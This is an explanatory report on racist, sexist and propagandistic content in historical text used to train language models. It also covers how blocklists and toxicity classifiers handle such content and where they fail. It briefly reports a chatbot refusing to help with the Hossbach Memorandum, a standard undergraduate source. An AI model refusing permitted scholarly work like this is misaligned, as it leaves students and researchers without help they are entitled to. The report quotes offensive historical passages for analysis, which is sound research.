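# Offensive and harmful content in historical text used to train language models, and the limits of moderating it

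## Old text as training data, and what is offensive in it

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text, called a corpus. Most of the text in today's corpora comes from the web, but in recent years libraries, universities and companies have also built historical corpora from old books, newspapers, court records and parliamentary debates. These contain racial abuse, contempt for women, religious hatred and state propaganda alongside recipes and shipping news, and no staff could read enough of the text to separate the offensive material from the rest.

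### Where the text comes from, and who wants it

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe one such corpus, of English writing from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of it is books from Harvard Library's collections, and a little under 2% is scanned books from the British Library. Small amounts come from Hansard (the record of debates in the British Parliament), the Old Bailey (London's central criminal court), the scientific papers of the Royal Society and some pamphlets. Newspapers are another big source of old text. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, extracted the text of 1,473,635 newspaper scans from Boston Public Library, dated 1795 to 1930.

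Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts scanned pages into text, but it makes mistakes when the pages are worn or crowded. In an advertisement for storage rooms in the Boston collection, a standard OCR program turned "Rooms" into "Revs s". A newer program recovered the whole sentence by predicting the missing letters, though Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that such predictions can introduce errors.

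Developers measure the result in tokens, the units of text a model processes, each usually a word or part of a word. The Boston newspapers came to 16.3 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 12 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute for forty hours a week about four centuries to finish.

The most obvious reason to train on old text is that its copyright has expired. In the United States, anything published before 1931 is now in the public domain. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) point to the lawsuits over newspaper articles in OpenAI's training data and to a growing demand for models whose training text anyone can inspect and share. Public-domain text meets that demand, but most of the text in Common Corpus, the multilingual collection they worked with, dates from the 18th and 19th centuries.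 Public-domain text is also much scarcer than web text, so developers can discard fewer doubtful passages before the loss matters.

In many languages, openly licensed text of any age is hard to find. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Open Korean Historical Corpus*, explain that the Korean government's corpora have licences that make it nearly impossible to release anything derived from them. So they gathered 17.7 million documents from 19 other sources, the oldest from the 7th century. Texts from before 1963, which are in the public domain in South Korea, make up 41.9% of the documents.

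Historians and social scientists have a different motive for training models on old text. Modern text records how past events turned out, so when a model trained on it makes a seemingly shrewd forecast about 1914, it may only be repeating its training data. Luo and colleagues avoid this with a historical model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen year.

### How a model takes it in

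Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, went through its 54 billion tokens about two and a half times. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true, false or hateful, so the model learns to predict slurs in the same way as any other text.

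Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers people. It can involve very little text. About a thousand examples were enough to get one version of TypewriterLM to follow instructions.

Researchers call hateful, abusive or discriminatory content toxic, but they define toxicity differently from study to study. Arnett and colleagues include bias by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, as well as violence. A toxicity classifier is a model that labels or scores text for toxicity. An output filter is a separate program that checks a finished model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep such a filter between the model and the public. Anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out, which is why Arnett and colleagues want developers of open models to start with the training text.

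### What is offensive in it

Open hatred is the easiest offensive content to recognise. Arnett and colleagues reprint a newspaper item from around 1890 in which the writer uses a slur for Black Americans and remarks on how cleverly the government disposes of them. His example is that the army's only Black officer has been posted to Haiti. He adds that a Black politician then contesting a seat in Congress will certainly not get it.

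Text that states discrimination as fact or law often contains no abusive words. An encyclopedia of 1910–11, still widely used online because its copyright has lapsed, presented the Ku Klux Klan as a force that restored order in the American South. In statutes, a clause sending Black and white children to separate schools reads much like a clause about drainage. UNC Libraries' *Project Overview* describes a corpus of the laws North Carolina's legislature passed between 1866/67 and 1967, and a second corpus of those that an algorithm identified as likely Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation. According to the African American Intellectual History Society's *‘On the Books’*, such laws were too numerous for historians to catalogue fully before the project, even for a single state.

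News reports carry this sort of prejudice too, and people are inconsistent in judging how serious it is. Arnett and colleagues scored a few newspaper passages by hand, from 0 (no bias) to 3. One is a report from Washington State about four drunken "Indians" who wreck a grocery store, followed by an item about a "Chinaman" who steals from a white woman. In a written comment, they called the report's description of Native Americans derogatory and offensive, but they scored the passage 0 for both racial bias and bias by origin. They gave a column of exercises to keep women slender a 3 for gender bias.

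Political propaganda is text written to win support for a regime or cause. *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), a German children's book of 1938, taught its readers to see Jews as poisonous mushrooms among edible ones. Song and colleagues warn of propaganda in the Korean corpus too, and of discrimination by gender, religion, class and region.

Some words that were ordinary when they were written have since become offensive. A reporter who wrote in 1900 that a Negro college had opened a new hall meant no insult by the word. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Race and Ethnicity Keyword Thesaurus for Chronicling America* (2022), a guide to the Library of Congress's newspaper archive, reports that a search for "African American" brings up 671 results, while a search for "Negro" brings up 2,686,588. Anyone who excluded text containing "Negro" as hateful would lose millions of results,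 including much of what these newspapers printed about Black life.

Library catalogues also contain prejudiced language. Cargnelutti and colleagues note that cataloguers routinely copy titles and descriptions from the source, and that standard subject terms can be decades old. If a cataloguer in the 1920s transcribed a slur from a pamphlet's title page, that record may still describe the scan today, and cleaning the pamphlet's text would not change the record.

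### Using a slur and mentioning it

Whether a passage is hateful depends on what its writer is doing with the words. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word, while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to hate speech. In one example, a writer asserts that Jews are greedy from birth, and another replies that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes and has nothing to do with how Jews actually handled money. The most offensive words appear in both passages, but only the first writer is attacking anyone.

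Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, to tell hate speech from rebuttals of it, and it mistook 20% of the rebuttals for hate speech. On the simpler question of whether a text was hateful, it wrongly flagged about 9% of them. The samples were small and the models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the direction of the error, which would silence people arguing against hatred. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) found the opposite error. It tested classifiers on 72 misogynist messages in a mixture of Hindi and English and 72 that condemned such language, with the slurs masked so that the classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words. The best of several simple word-based classifiers cleared all 72 condemnations, but it also passed 14 of the abusive messages as harmless.

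Neither test used historical text, where it can be hard to tell whether offensive words are the writer's own. A witness at the Old Bailey repeats a threat, or an abolitionist quotes a slaveholder at length, and OCR may have lost the quotation marks. Fiction is even harder to judge. In an adventure story that Arnett and colleagues reprint, a ruffian calls a Black man a hog. The insult alone could be there to show the ruffian's character, but the narrator, whom the reader is presumably meant to like, then dwells on the white teeth chattering in the man's "black head".

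### Who is missing

A corpus can also mislead because of what it lacks. Klein, in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, observes that there are very few first-hand accounts by enslaved people, because the people in power controlled who could write and what entered the archive. Ohio Memory's *The Immigration and Citizenship Thesaurus for Chronicling America* notes that most newspapers in the Library of Congress archive are in English and had white publishers and editors, despite efforts to add more of the ethnic press.

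Training data also depends on which texts survived. The Imjin War of 1592–1598 destroyed many older Korean texts, and in the corpus of Song and colleagues modern writing far outweighs early writing. Where books did survive, libraries chose which ones to acquire, and someone later chose which shelves to scan. To measure the combined effect, Riddell and Bassett (2020), in *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, searched four major digital libraries for 126 novels taken from complete lists of those first published in the British Isles in 1836 and 1838.

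| Novels of 1836 and 1838 | Available as scans |
|---|---|
| By men, in several volumes | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| By women, in several volumes | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| By men, in one volume | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| By women, in one volume | 19 of 28 (68%) |

The British Library had scanned none of its 37 multivolume novels from 1836, and Riddell and Bassett could not explain why. Among its single-volume novels, the author's gender made no visible difference to whether a book was scanned. The library received new books by law, so the gender gap elsewhere probably has more to do with what other libraries collected than with the scanning. This evidence covers only two years of fiction, but developers seldom have anything better. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021), for example, reports that it remains unclear how the roughly 48,000 English books that the British Library digitised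 with Microsoft were chosen.

Deleting offensive passages doesn't fix any of this, because it only removes text. If white publishers produced 95 of every 100 articles in a newspaper corpus, and a perfect filter removed ten racist ones of those 95, the white publishers' share would fall to 94.4%, and everyone else would still have five articles. A real filter may also remove some of those five. Klein points out that filtering by a list of bad words also removes criticism of those words and discussion by people who want to reclaim them.

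Training data can also leave gaps in a model's answers without containing any offensive sentences. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) asked four leading chatbots in June 2025 to explain good forest management. All four left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental research documents extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. Waddington, a historian, attributes the omission to training data that is overwhelmingly Western and in English. That is plausible, although the answers alone cannot establish the cause.

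### Three harms, and what people can do about them

People who worry about offensive text in training data may have any of three harms in mind. The most familiar is that a model repeats the prejudice as its own description of the world. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) had the image service Midjourney caption photographs from "human zoos", 19th- and 20th-century exhibitions of colonised people. Of 3,800 captions, 28.4% presented the people as exotic or strange, 26.8% as childlike, and 11.1% as animals or objects. The training material included modern criticism of colonialism as well as colonial archives, but the criticism was evidently not enough to prevent such captions.

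A reader may also come across the original material without context. When Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, it returned a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The file was a neo-Nazi edition whose preface honoured the book's publisher as a martyr. Waddington recognised it at once, but a student might not have.

The third harm is that removing offensive text can falsify the historical record. A historian tracing racist language in the press through a cleaned corpus would find a decline that never happened. Two American newspaper datasets keep offensive text for this reason. *American Stories* (2023) argues that filtering would invalidate research on historical contexts and on how words changed their meaning, and *Newswire* (2024) makes the same argument for social science. They differ on training AI models. *American Stories* recommends against training generative models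 on its text, though it allows for a "historically-oriented" language model, while *Newswire* lists language model training among its uses. Restricting the finished model can have a similar effect to removing text. When Waddington gave one chatbot a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg exhibit that undergraduates have studied for decades, it replied only that it did not have the capacity to help.

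Measures against one of these harms can easily worsen another, and developers and archivists often combine several measures. They can remove offensive passages or whole documents before training, or rewrite them, usually by having another model produce a milder version. They can also keep the original words and add a warning label. They can document the corpus in a datasheet, which describes how it was made, what it contains and what it should not be used for. Or they can leave the corpus unchanged and correct the model through post-training or an output filter.

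## Removing listed words: old novels, web pages and court records

The easiest way to take offensive language out of a corpus is to search for words on a list, called a blocklist. A program can check billions of words against the list without anyone reading them, and outsiders can read the list to see what it will catch. Developers still have to decide what the program does with a match. For PG-19, a collection of old books, they replaced the word, and for C4, a collection of web pages, they removed the whole page. For Pile of Law, a collection of legal text, they tried several automatic filters and then decided to remove nothing.

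### Replacing the word

*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) introduced PG-19, a collection of books for testing how well a language model uses the earlier parts of a long text. The texts in existing test sets were too short for this. The Wikipedia articles in one popular set, for example, averaged 3,600 words. PG-19 contains 28,752 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books whose US copyright has expired. The books average 69,000 words each and total nearly two billion words. All were published before 1919, which avoided complications with international copyright.

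Rae and colleagues changed very little in the text. They removed the licence notices and replaced discriminatory words with placeholders, using a list from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, but left the surrounding text as it was. If they had treated the newspaper item of around 1890 about the army's only Black officer this way, the slur would be gone, but the writer would still be admiring the government for disposing of Black men, and any reader could tell from the rest of the item whom he meant. The encyclopedia article that praised the Ku Klux Klan for restoring order might not change at all.

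The replacement probably makes even less difference to a model than to a human reader. Rae and colleagues call the placeholder "unique", and its form suggests that each listed word had its own. If so, the procedure works like a simple cipher. A model learns a word from the words around it, so it would associate the placeholder with whatever contempt the books attached to the slur. It would not learn how to spell the slur, and a model trained only on PG-19 would be very unlikely to print it. The replacement is therefore of some use in keeping a chatbot from swearing at people, but of much less use in keeping it from reproducing the views in the books.

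The list was also a poor match for the books. Ofcom's *Attitudes to potentially offensive language and gestures on TV and radio* (2016) is a guide for broadcasters, based on research with 248 people around the UK. The participants found it hard to judge a word without knowing how someone had used it, so the guide advises treating the ratings with care. Its discriminatory words include "fairy", "pansy", "vegetable", "special" and "spade", which all have ordinary meanings too. It rates "Negro" as strong language that is problematic outside a proper historical context, which a book from 1900 provides.

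Rae and colleagues do not say which of these words they replaced, or whether they checked the meaning first. If they applied the whole list mechanically, they also replaced harmless uses with placeholders, in passages about fairy tales, kitchen gardens and special trains.

The list also lacks many of the insults that old books contain. Its section on race and ethnicity has no word for Native Americans. "Savage" and "Chinaman" are missing too, presumably because the researchers were asking about present-day British television.

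Ofcom has since revised the list twice. Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio* describes a 2021 survey that covered 186 words. The latest version of Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2021) came out in October 2026. For that version, 4,289 adults rated 183 terms, and a separate report explains how context changes what people will accept. PG-19 still has the placeholders from the 2016 list.

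PG-19 still has the dated style and biases of historical writing after the word replacements, so Google DeepMind's *PG-19 Language Modelling Benchmark*, the notes that accompany the download, recommends against training a general-purpose model on it. At least one widely used general-purpose corpus later included it anyway. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "pg19"* repeats the warning in its summary, but its sections on bias and social impact contain only a note that more information is needed. The card recorded 4,522 downloads in one month.

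### Discarding the page

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a blocklist. The list, originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene queries, included "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

The effect of a rule like this is usually hidden, because developers seldom publish the text they discard. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released C4 both with and without the blocklist step. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it cut the number of tokens by about 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The discarded pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained.

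Longer documents are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose a listed word turns up at random once in every 100,000 words. The chance that a text of n words contains at least one is then 1 − e^(−n/100,000), which is about 0.4% for a 430-word web page and about 50% for a 69,000-word book. Real slurs cluster in certain books, so the true figure for books would be lower, but anyone who used C4's rule on a library would still lose whole volumes over single words. The rule would remove Frederick Douglass's 1845 account of his enslavement, one of the scarce first-hand accounts by enslaved people, because he quotes a slur from the man who forbade his reading lessons.

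Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages the blocklist had discarded and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Sorting by topic cannot show how many of the remaining 69% were hateful, so some of them may have been removed correctly. But the blocklist removed any page containing the word "sex", which can easily appear in medical advice.

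They then looked at mentions of 22 identities, such as religions, races and sexual orientations, and compared how often each appeared on discarded pages with how often it would have appeared there by chance. Sexual orientations were the most overrepresented. They also checked by hand a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, but 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

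The dialect figures are more lopsided. Dodge and colleagues estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The gap may be partly circular, because the blocklist contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a model trained on tweets may well treat that word as a sign of African American English. The blocklist also only partly explains why C4 contains so little African American English. After filtering, 0.07% of pages were in this dialect. The blocklist had removed two-fifths of such pages, which implies that they made up only about 0.11% of the Common Crawl pages before filtering.

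Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all, partly because how offensive a word is depends on who says it.

### What remains in filtered text

Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of the filtered version of C4 that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Positive words made up 73.2% of these words around "Jewish" and 65.7% around "Arab". The gap was narrower in pages from the *New York Times* and absent in pages from Al Jazeera. A blocklist could not close this gap, which comes from millions of ordinary words such as "attack" or "celebrate" and from what each publication chose to report.

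Some developers filter for quality instead. They train a small model on Wikipedia and calculate each web page's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the page's words. Pages that read like Wikipedia score low, and developers can discard those that score high. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested whether this also removes hateful text. They sampled 1% of a Common Crawl release from late 2020, about 5.8 million pages, and divided them into three equal groups by perplexity. They searched for sexual and hateful terms using word lists, and ran two hate-speech classifiers, HateSonar and Delimit.

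| Pages with | Whole sample | Most like Wikipedia | Least like Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| Three or more hateful terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| A flag from HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| A flag from Delimit | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

The quality filter would have removed most of the heavily sexual pages but would have had little effect on hate speech. Delimit found slightly more hate speech in the best-written third of the pages than in the worst-written third. An essay on racial supremacy can look a lot like an encyclopedia article, unlike a pornographic site's strings of keywords. Much of the racism in old books and encyclopedias is in polished prose, so a quality filter would be even less likely to catch it.

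Luccioni and Viviano counted a page as hateful only if it had at least three terms from their list, because they knew that word lists flag many innocent pages. Under C4's rule of a single match, the figure would have been 17.78% instead of 6.38%. The classifiers and the word list also tended to flag different pages. The word list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Each percentage reflects what a program flagged, so none can be taken as the true amount of hate speech.

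### Slurs and discrimination in court records

Courts print offensive language for reasons that novelists and website owners do not have. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 sources, including court opinions, statutes, contracts and legislative records. In most English-speaking countries, judges and lawyers who use racist slurs themselves risk professional sanctions, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to complain about them. But a judge deciding whether a supervisor harassed an employee must establish what the supervisor said, and judges commonly spell the words out. Henderson and colleagues therefore expect most slurs in recent court opinions to be quotations.

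Older opinions are different because courts used to enforce discrimination themselves. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that a Black man descended from enslaved people could not be a citizen. Courts in English-speaking countries follow earlier rulings on a question, so a modern opinion may rest on a case from a time when the law openly discriminated. Even a court that strikes down a racist law has to explain what the law said. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court quoted Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in the opinion that struck it down.

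Henderson and colleagues tried four existing toxicity filters on passages from these two cases and from *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), another civil rights case. Each filter rates how likely a passage is to be toxic on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Passage | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter*: the majority needs no protection from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
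| *Loving*: the marriage ban, quoted in order to strike it down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott*: descendants of enslaved people are not citizens | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

All four filters gave *Loving* a higher score than *Dred Scott*. A developer can make a filter stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it removes text, but no setting would remove the *Dred Scott* passage and keep the one from *Loving*. Three passages are far too few to measure how often filters rank passages in the wrong order.

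A larger set of Supreme Court sentences showed the same pattern. Perspective and profanity-check agreed little on which sentences were toxic, especially in older cases. The share of sentences in civil rights cases that the filters flagged as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation. Henderson and colleagues think the Court quoted racist laws in many of these cases before striking them down. A developer who discarded every document containing a flagged sentence could remove many of the rulings that ended segregation but keep *Dred Scott*.

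The scores also depended on how much text a filter saw at once. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen had scored as most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. In some cases the extra text may have shown that the court was only quoting someone, but other passages got low scores even though they were still plainly toxic. When filtering a corpus of long books, the choice between scoring sentences and scoring pages could therefore matter as much as the choice of filter.

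They left the offensive language in the published dataset and gave several reasons. Civil rights rulings refer to unjust laws, and a model that works with law needs to understand them. The public has an interest in what courts decided, and the decisions may still bind people. Many of the slurs are there only to describe the facts of a case. Finally, researchers who want to build better filters need text on which existing ones fail.

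That last reason supports publishing the dataset, but it doesn't help a developer who trains a chatbot on it before the better filter exists. Henderson and colleagues also saw a problem with quotations, because some widely used models at the time could take in at most 512 tokens at once. If a quoted rant fills most of that space, the judge's explanation is cut off and the model learns the rant as if the judge had written it. Current models take in far more text, so this is less of a problem now, but it can return if a developer cuts documents into short pieces for training.

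### One word in three contexts

Ofcom lists "spade" as a word derogatory to Black people. The invented sentences below use it as an insult, as evidence and as the name of a tool. The last column applies the standard Henderson and colleagues draw from the rules for lawyers, which is to remove slurs that a writer uses intentionally and keep references to them.

| Sentence | Replace the word | Discard the document | Apply the lawyers' standard |
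|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't have a spade working in my shop." | The refusal to hire a Black worker remains | The insult goes, with everything around it | Remove |
| "The owner said he wouldn't have a spade working in his shop." | The reader can't see the words the court is judging | The whole ruling goes | Keep |
| "She left the spade beside the potato bed." | A harmless sentence no longer makes sense | A gardening book goes | Keep |

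A blocklist treats the three sentences alike because it only matches letters. A program that also checked nearby words could easily pick out the gardening sentence. Separating the insult from the evidence is harder because the two sentences share most of their words and differ mainly in who is speaking.

The date of a text would help too. The use of "spade" as an insult dates from the 1920s, so in books from before 1919 the word nearly always means a tool or a playing card. A list that recorded when each word acquired its offensive meaning would avoid mistaking these uses for the insult, and checking dates would take little computation. The list would still not distinguish the insult from a spade described as evidence in a newspaper from 1935.

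### Learning a filter from the courts

Henderson and colleagues propose that a model could learn what to filter from the decisions of courts and legislatures, which have long debated what to publish and what to withhold, instead of relying on blocklists or ready-made filters. They tested this idea on privacy, using published decisions of the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which names some applicants and identifies others only by their initials. They hid the references to the applicants and trained a small model to predict which practice the Board had followed. The model reached an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged passages that were correctly flagged, with recall, the share of passages needing a flag that the model found.

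They then added a sentence to short biographies of unrelated people, stating, for example, that the person was seeking asylum or had committed a crime. The model became more likely to recommend using initials for people who had sought asylum or survived torture, and less likely to recommend them for offenders. Federal regulations make a similar distinction, so the model had learned part of how the Board actually decides.

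"Pile of Law" tested existing toxicity filters but did not train its own. Its method of learning a filter from legal decisions would be much harder to apply to toxicity. In the immigration cases, each decision shows whether the Board chose to use a name or initials, but courts don't mark which passages are hateful. A researcher could record whether judges spelled out a slur or replaced it with dashes, but a model trained on those records would learn how judges print slurs, not whether a passage belongs in a training corpus.

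The age of some opinions makes the problem worse. A model trained on court opinions from 1857 would learn to treat the reasoning in *Dred Scott* as normal judicial language. If it were trained only on recent opinions, it would encounter unfamiliar wording in the old ones, where the existing filters already disagreed most.

Legal rules also forbid less than many people would want removed. They prohibit open slurs but allow subtler prejudice, and some lawyers consider it their duty to use a stereotype if it helps a client. The professional rules for lawyers do not apply to legislators, so the approach offers little help with parliamentary debates. Novelists and newspaper editors in 1890 also had no opposing lawyer to object to what they published. Henderson and colleagues present legal standards as a minimum. Their case for learning privacy rules is promising. For hateful language, they offer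 a clear principle, that quoting a slur differs from using one, but no working filter.

### Word lists in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to know how many recent models depend on blocklists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 papers and technical reports on English language models and their training data, including several from late 2024. They found word lists or similar rules in the accounts of C4, Falcon and Gemma, and toxicity classifiers in those of Qwen, Gemma and the Dolma corpus. Gemma's developers described their filters only in general terms. They found no mention of filtering harmful content in reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Developers have become less willing to disclose their filters, so some may use blocklists that outsiders cannot inspect.

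Falcon's developers also blocked entire websites by address. That works well on the web, where one site may publish thousands of hateful pages, but scanned books have no web addresses of their own. The nearest equivalent would be to exclude particular authors or newspapers, but excluding a racist newspaper would also remove harmless text such as shipping news.

Stranisci and Hardmeier used word lists to measure whom a filter affects. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 Common Crawl release and identified the people named in them. C4's list would have removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities in the West, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. A list made specifically for hate speech removed far less overall, and its highest rate was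 0.9%, for women in this second group.

The figures show that a developer who picks one list over another is also choosing which people will appear less often in the corpus. The lists are meant to remove abuse, but the figures do not measure how many of the removed sentences abused the women they named.

A list can also help people find text without removing any of it. The National Endowment for the Humanities' guide to old American newspapers gives researchers historical terms to search for, including offensive ones. A reader can dismiss a wrong match in a few seconds, whereas C4's rule would remove the whole document. But someone still has to read the results, and a search for "Negro" alone returns millions.

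## Toxicity detectors tested on old text

Unlike a blocklist, a toxicity classifier uses the context around a word. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled toxic or harmless. Most of these examples are recent online comments, so a classifier that works well on a web forum may fail on a sermon from 1580 or a newspaper from 1900.

A toxicity detector can fail on old text for four reasons. Scanning errors may have garbled the words. Words may have changed meaning since the text appeared. The writer may have expressed contempt politely, without insults. And the people who decide which answers are correct may disagree. Better models can reduce errors from bad scans and changed meanings, and they have made some progress with polite prejudice, but they can't eliminate disagreement over which answers are correct.

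### Contempt without insults

The *Chanson de Roland*, a French epic from around 1100, tells how Charlemagne's rearguard dies in an ambush and how he avenges it. Its Muslims worship idols, although Islam forbids idolatry. When Charlemagne takes Saragossa, his men baptise more than 100,000 people and hang, burn or otherwise kill anyone who resists, all of which the narrator presents as right. The narrator also calls Ethiopia a cursed land and describes its soldiers as blacker than ink, with only their teeth white.

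In *Responsible AI and the Middle Ages*, Demelas (2026) ran 2,605 sentences of the poem through the multilingual version of Detoxify, one of the filters that Henderson and colleagues tried on court opinions. It flagged some of the explicit threats and insults but systematically missed the false picture of Islam, the forced conversions and the anti-Black racism.

Demelas used Joseph Bédier's translation into modern French, so neither medieval spelling nor bad scanning can explain the misses. Detoxify more likely missed these sentences because it was trained mainly on social media, where abusive people tend to use abusive words. A sentence reporting that 100,000 people accepted baptism contains no abusive words, and a reader who saw it alone might not object to it either, because the threat of the gallows is in a different sentence. Scoring longer passages might therefore catch some of what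 Detoxify missed, but it would not help with the lines about the Ethiopians, which are racist on their own.

Larger models have a similar weakness on present-day text. Ye, Song and colleagues found that several large language models did consistently worse on hateful text without swear words and on harmless swearing than on obvious cases. Adding or hiding a swear word could flip a model's answer.

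*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) adapted general-purpose language models to recognise hatred that a writer only implies. The adapted models' F1 scores beat the best earlier methods by at most 1.10 percentage points when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, and by up to 20.35 points when they came from different datasets. The larger gain is encouraging for old books, which always differ from the training examples, but the researchers tested only modern text.

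### Measuring how a word changed

To tell whether a detector has misunderstood an old word, researchers need to know what the word used to suggest. They can't ask readers from 1750, so they infer it from the company the word kept. Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Chronoberg*, did this with 25,061 English books from Project Gutenberg, published between 1750 and 2000, in four steps:

1. They divided the books into five 50-year periods and trained a small model on each. The model gives every word a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, based on the five words on either side of it wherever it appears. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors.
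2. They aligned the five sets of vectors, so that they could compare a word's vector from the 1750s with its vector from the 1950s.
3. For each word in each period, they found the 20 words with the most similar vectors that also appear in a modern lexicon. The lexicon contains people's ratings of about 45,000 words, which run from −1 for unpleasant to 1 for pleasant.
4. They averaged the 20 ratings. If the ratings are r₁ to r₂₀, the word's score for that period is (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀) / 20.

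"Germs" scored 0.15 in the earliest period, when the word meant a seed or the origin of something, and −0.61 in the latest, when it mostly meant a cause of disease. Altogether, 7,885 words went from positive to negative between periods and 8,787 went from negative to positive.

The ratings in step 3 are modern, so a word's score will be inaccurate if its neighbours have also changed. Some results look like noise. "Bewitchments" ended with the maximum score of 1.00, probably because it hardly occurs in late 20th-century books. Unpleasant words are not necessarily offensive, either. "Homeless" fell from 0.11 to −0.56 as people came to associate it with urban poverty, but it did not become a slur.

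Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Detecting Lexical Change of Hate Speech in Historical Data*, tried to measure hatefulness directly in English religious pamphlets from 1530–1552 and 1580–1603. A historian picked ten hateful words from the later period and matched each with a neutral word for the same people, such as "papists" with "catholikes" and "harlots" with "women". The researchers used MacBERTh, a model trained on English from 1450 to 1950, to turn all twenty words into vectors. They then subtracted each neutral word's vector from the vector of its hateful counterpart and averaged the ten differences to get a direction from neutral towards hateful. They scored other words by how closely their vectors pointed in that direction.

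To find any change in a word's meaning, they hid the word in sentences from the two periods, had MacBERTh guess the missing word, and compared the guesses. If both the guesses and the word's hatefulness changed, the word may have gained or lost a hateful sense. "Foxes", for example, became more common as an insult towards the end of the century.

For each period, the historian checked the 25 highest-scoring words and confirmed 22 to 24 of them as hateful. That is impressive for a method that starts from ten pairs of words, though the confirmed words include "robbers" and "liars", which few people would call hate speech today. The check did not measure how many hateful words scored low.

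### Detectors on 250 years of books

Hegde and colleagues then ran modern hate-speech detectors on their books. They first tried sixteen detectors on present-day test sentences, where many did no better than chance, and kept two of the better ones. A RoBERTa model, which had the highest recall, flagged sentences first, and Perspective, which had the highest precision, checked those sentences. They ran OpenAI's moderation tool separately.

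Both systems flagged "They carry faggots", from the 1850s, when the word meant bundles of firewood. They also flagged a 1900s prospector's warning about what would happen if someone should "get gay", which meant to get cheeky. But both also flagged "Black should never be worn at a wedding", although "black" still means the same colour. In that case, the detectors seem to have reacted to a word that often appears in racist comments, which would be a mistake in a text of any age.

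To estimate how common such mistakes are, Hegde and colleagues took every sentence that RoBERTa had flagged and checked whether its emotional score was positive. They reasoned that a hateful sentence could not have a positive score. The score was positive for 59% of the flagged sentences from the earliest periods and about 50% of those from the latest.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. To score a sentence, Hegde and colleagues averaged the adjectives, verbs and adverbs in each clause and took the lowest average. They left out nouns, which include most slurs. A sentence from the 1900s asserting that Black people have no loyalty as a race scored −0.02, within the range they treat as neutral. So when the score and the detector disagree, the detector may be right. The disagreement rate was also about 50% for fairly recent books, so the age of the language can explain only nine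 percentage points. The detectors disagreed with each other even more often, with RoBERTa and OpenAI's tool differing on about 85% of cases.

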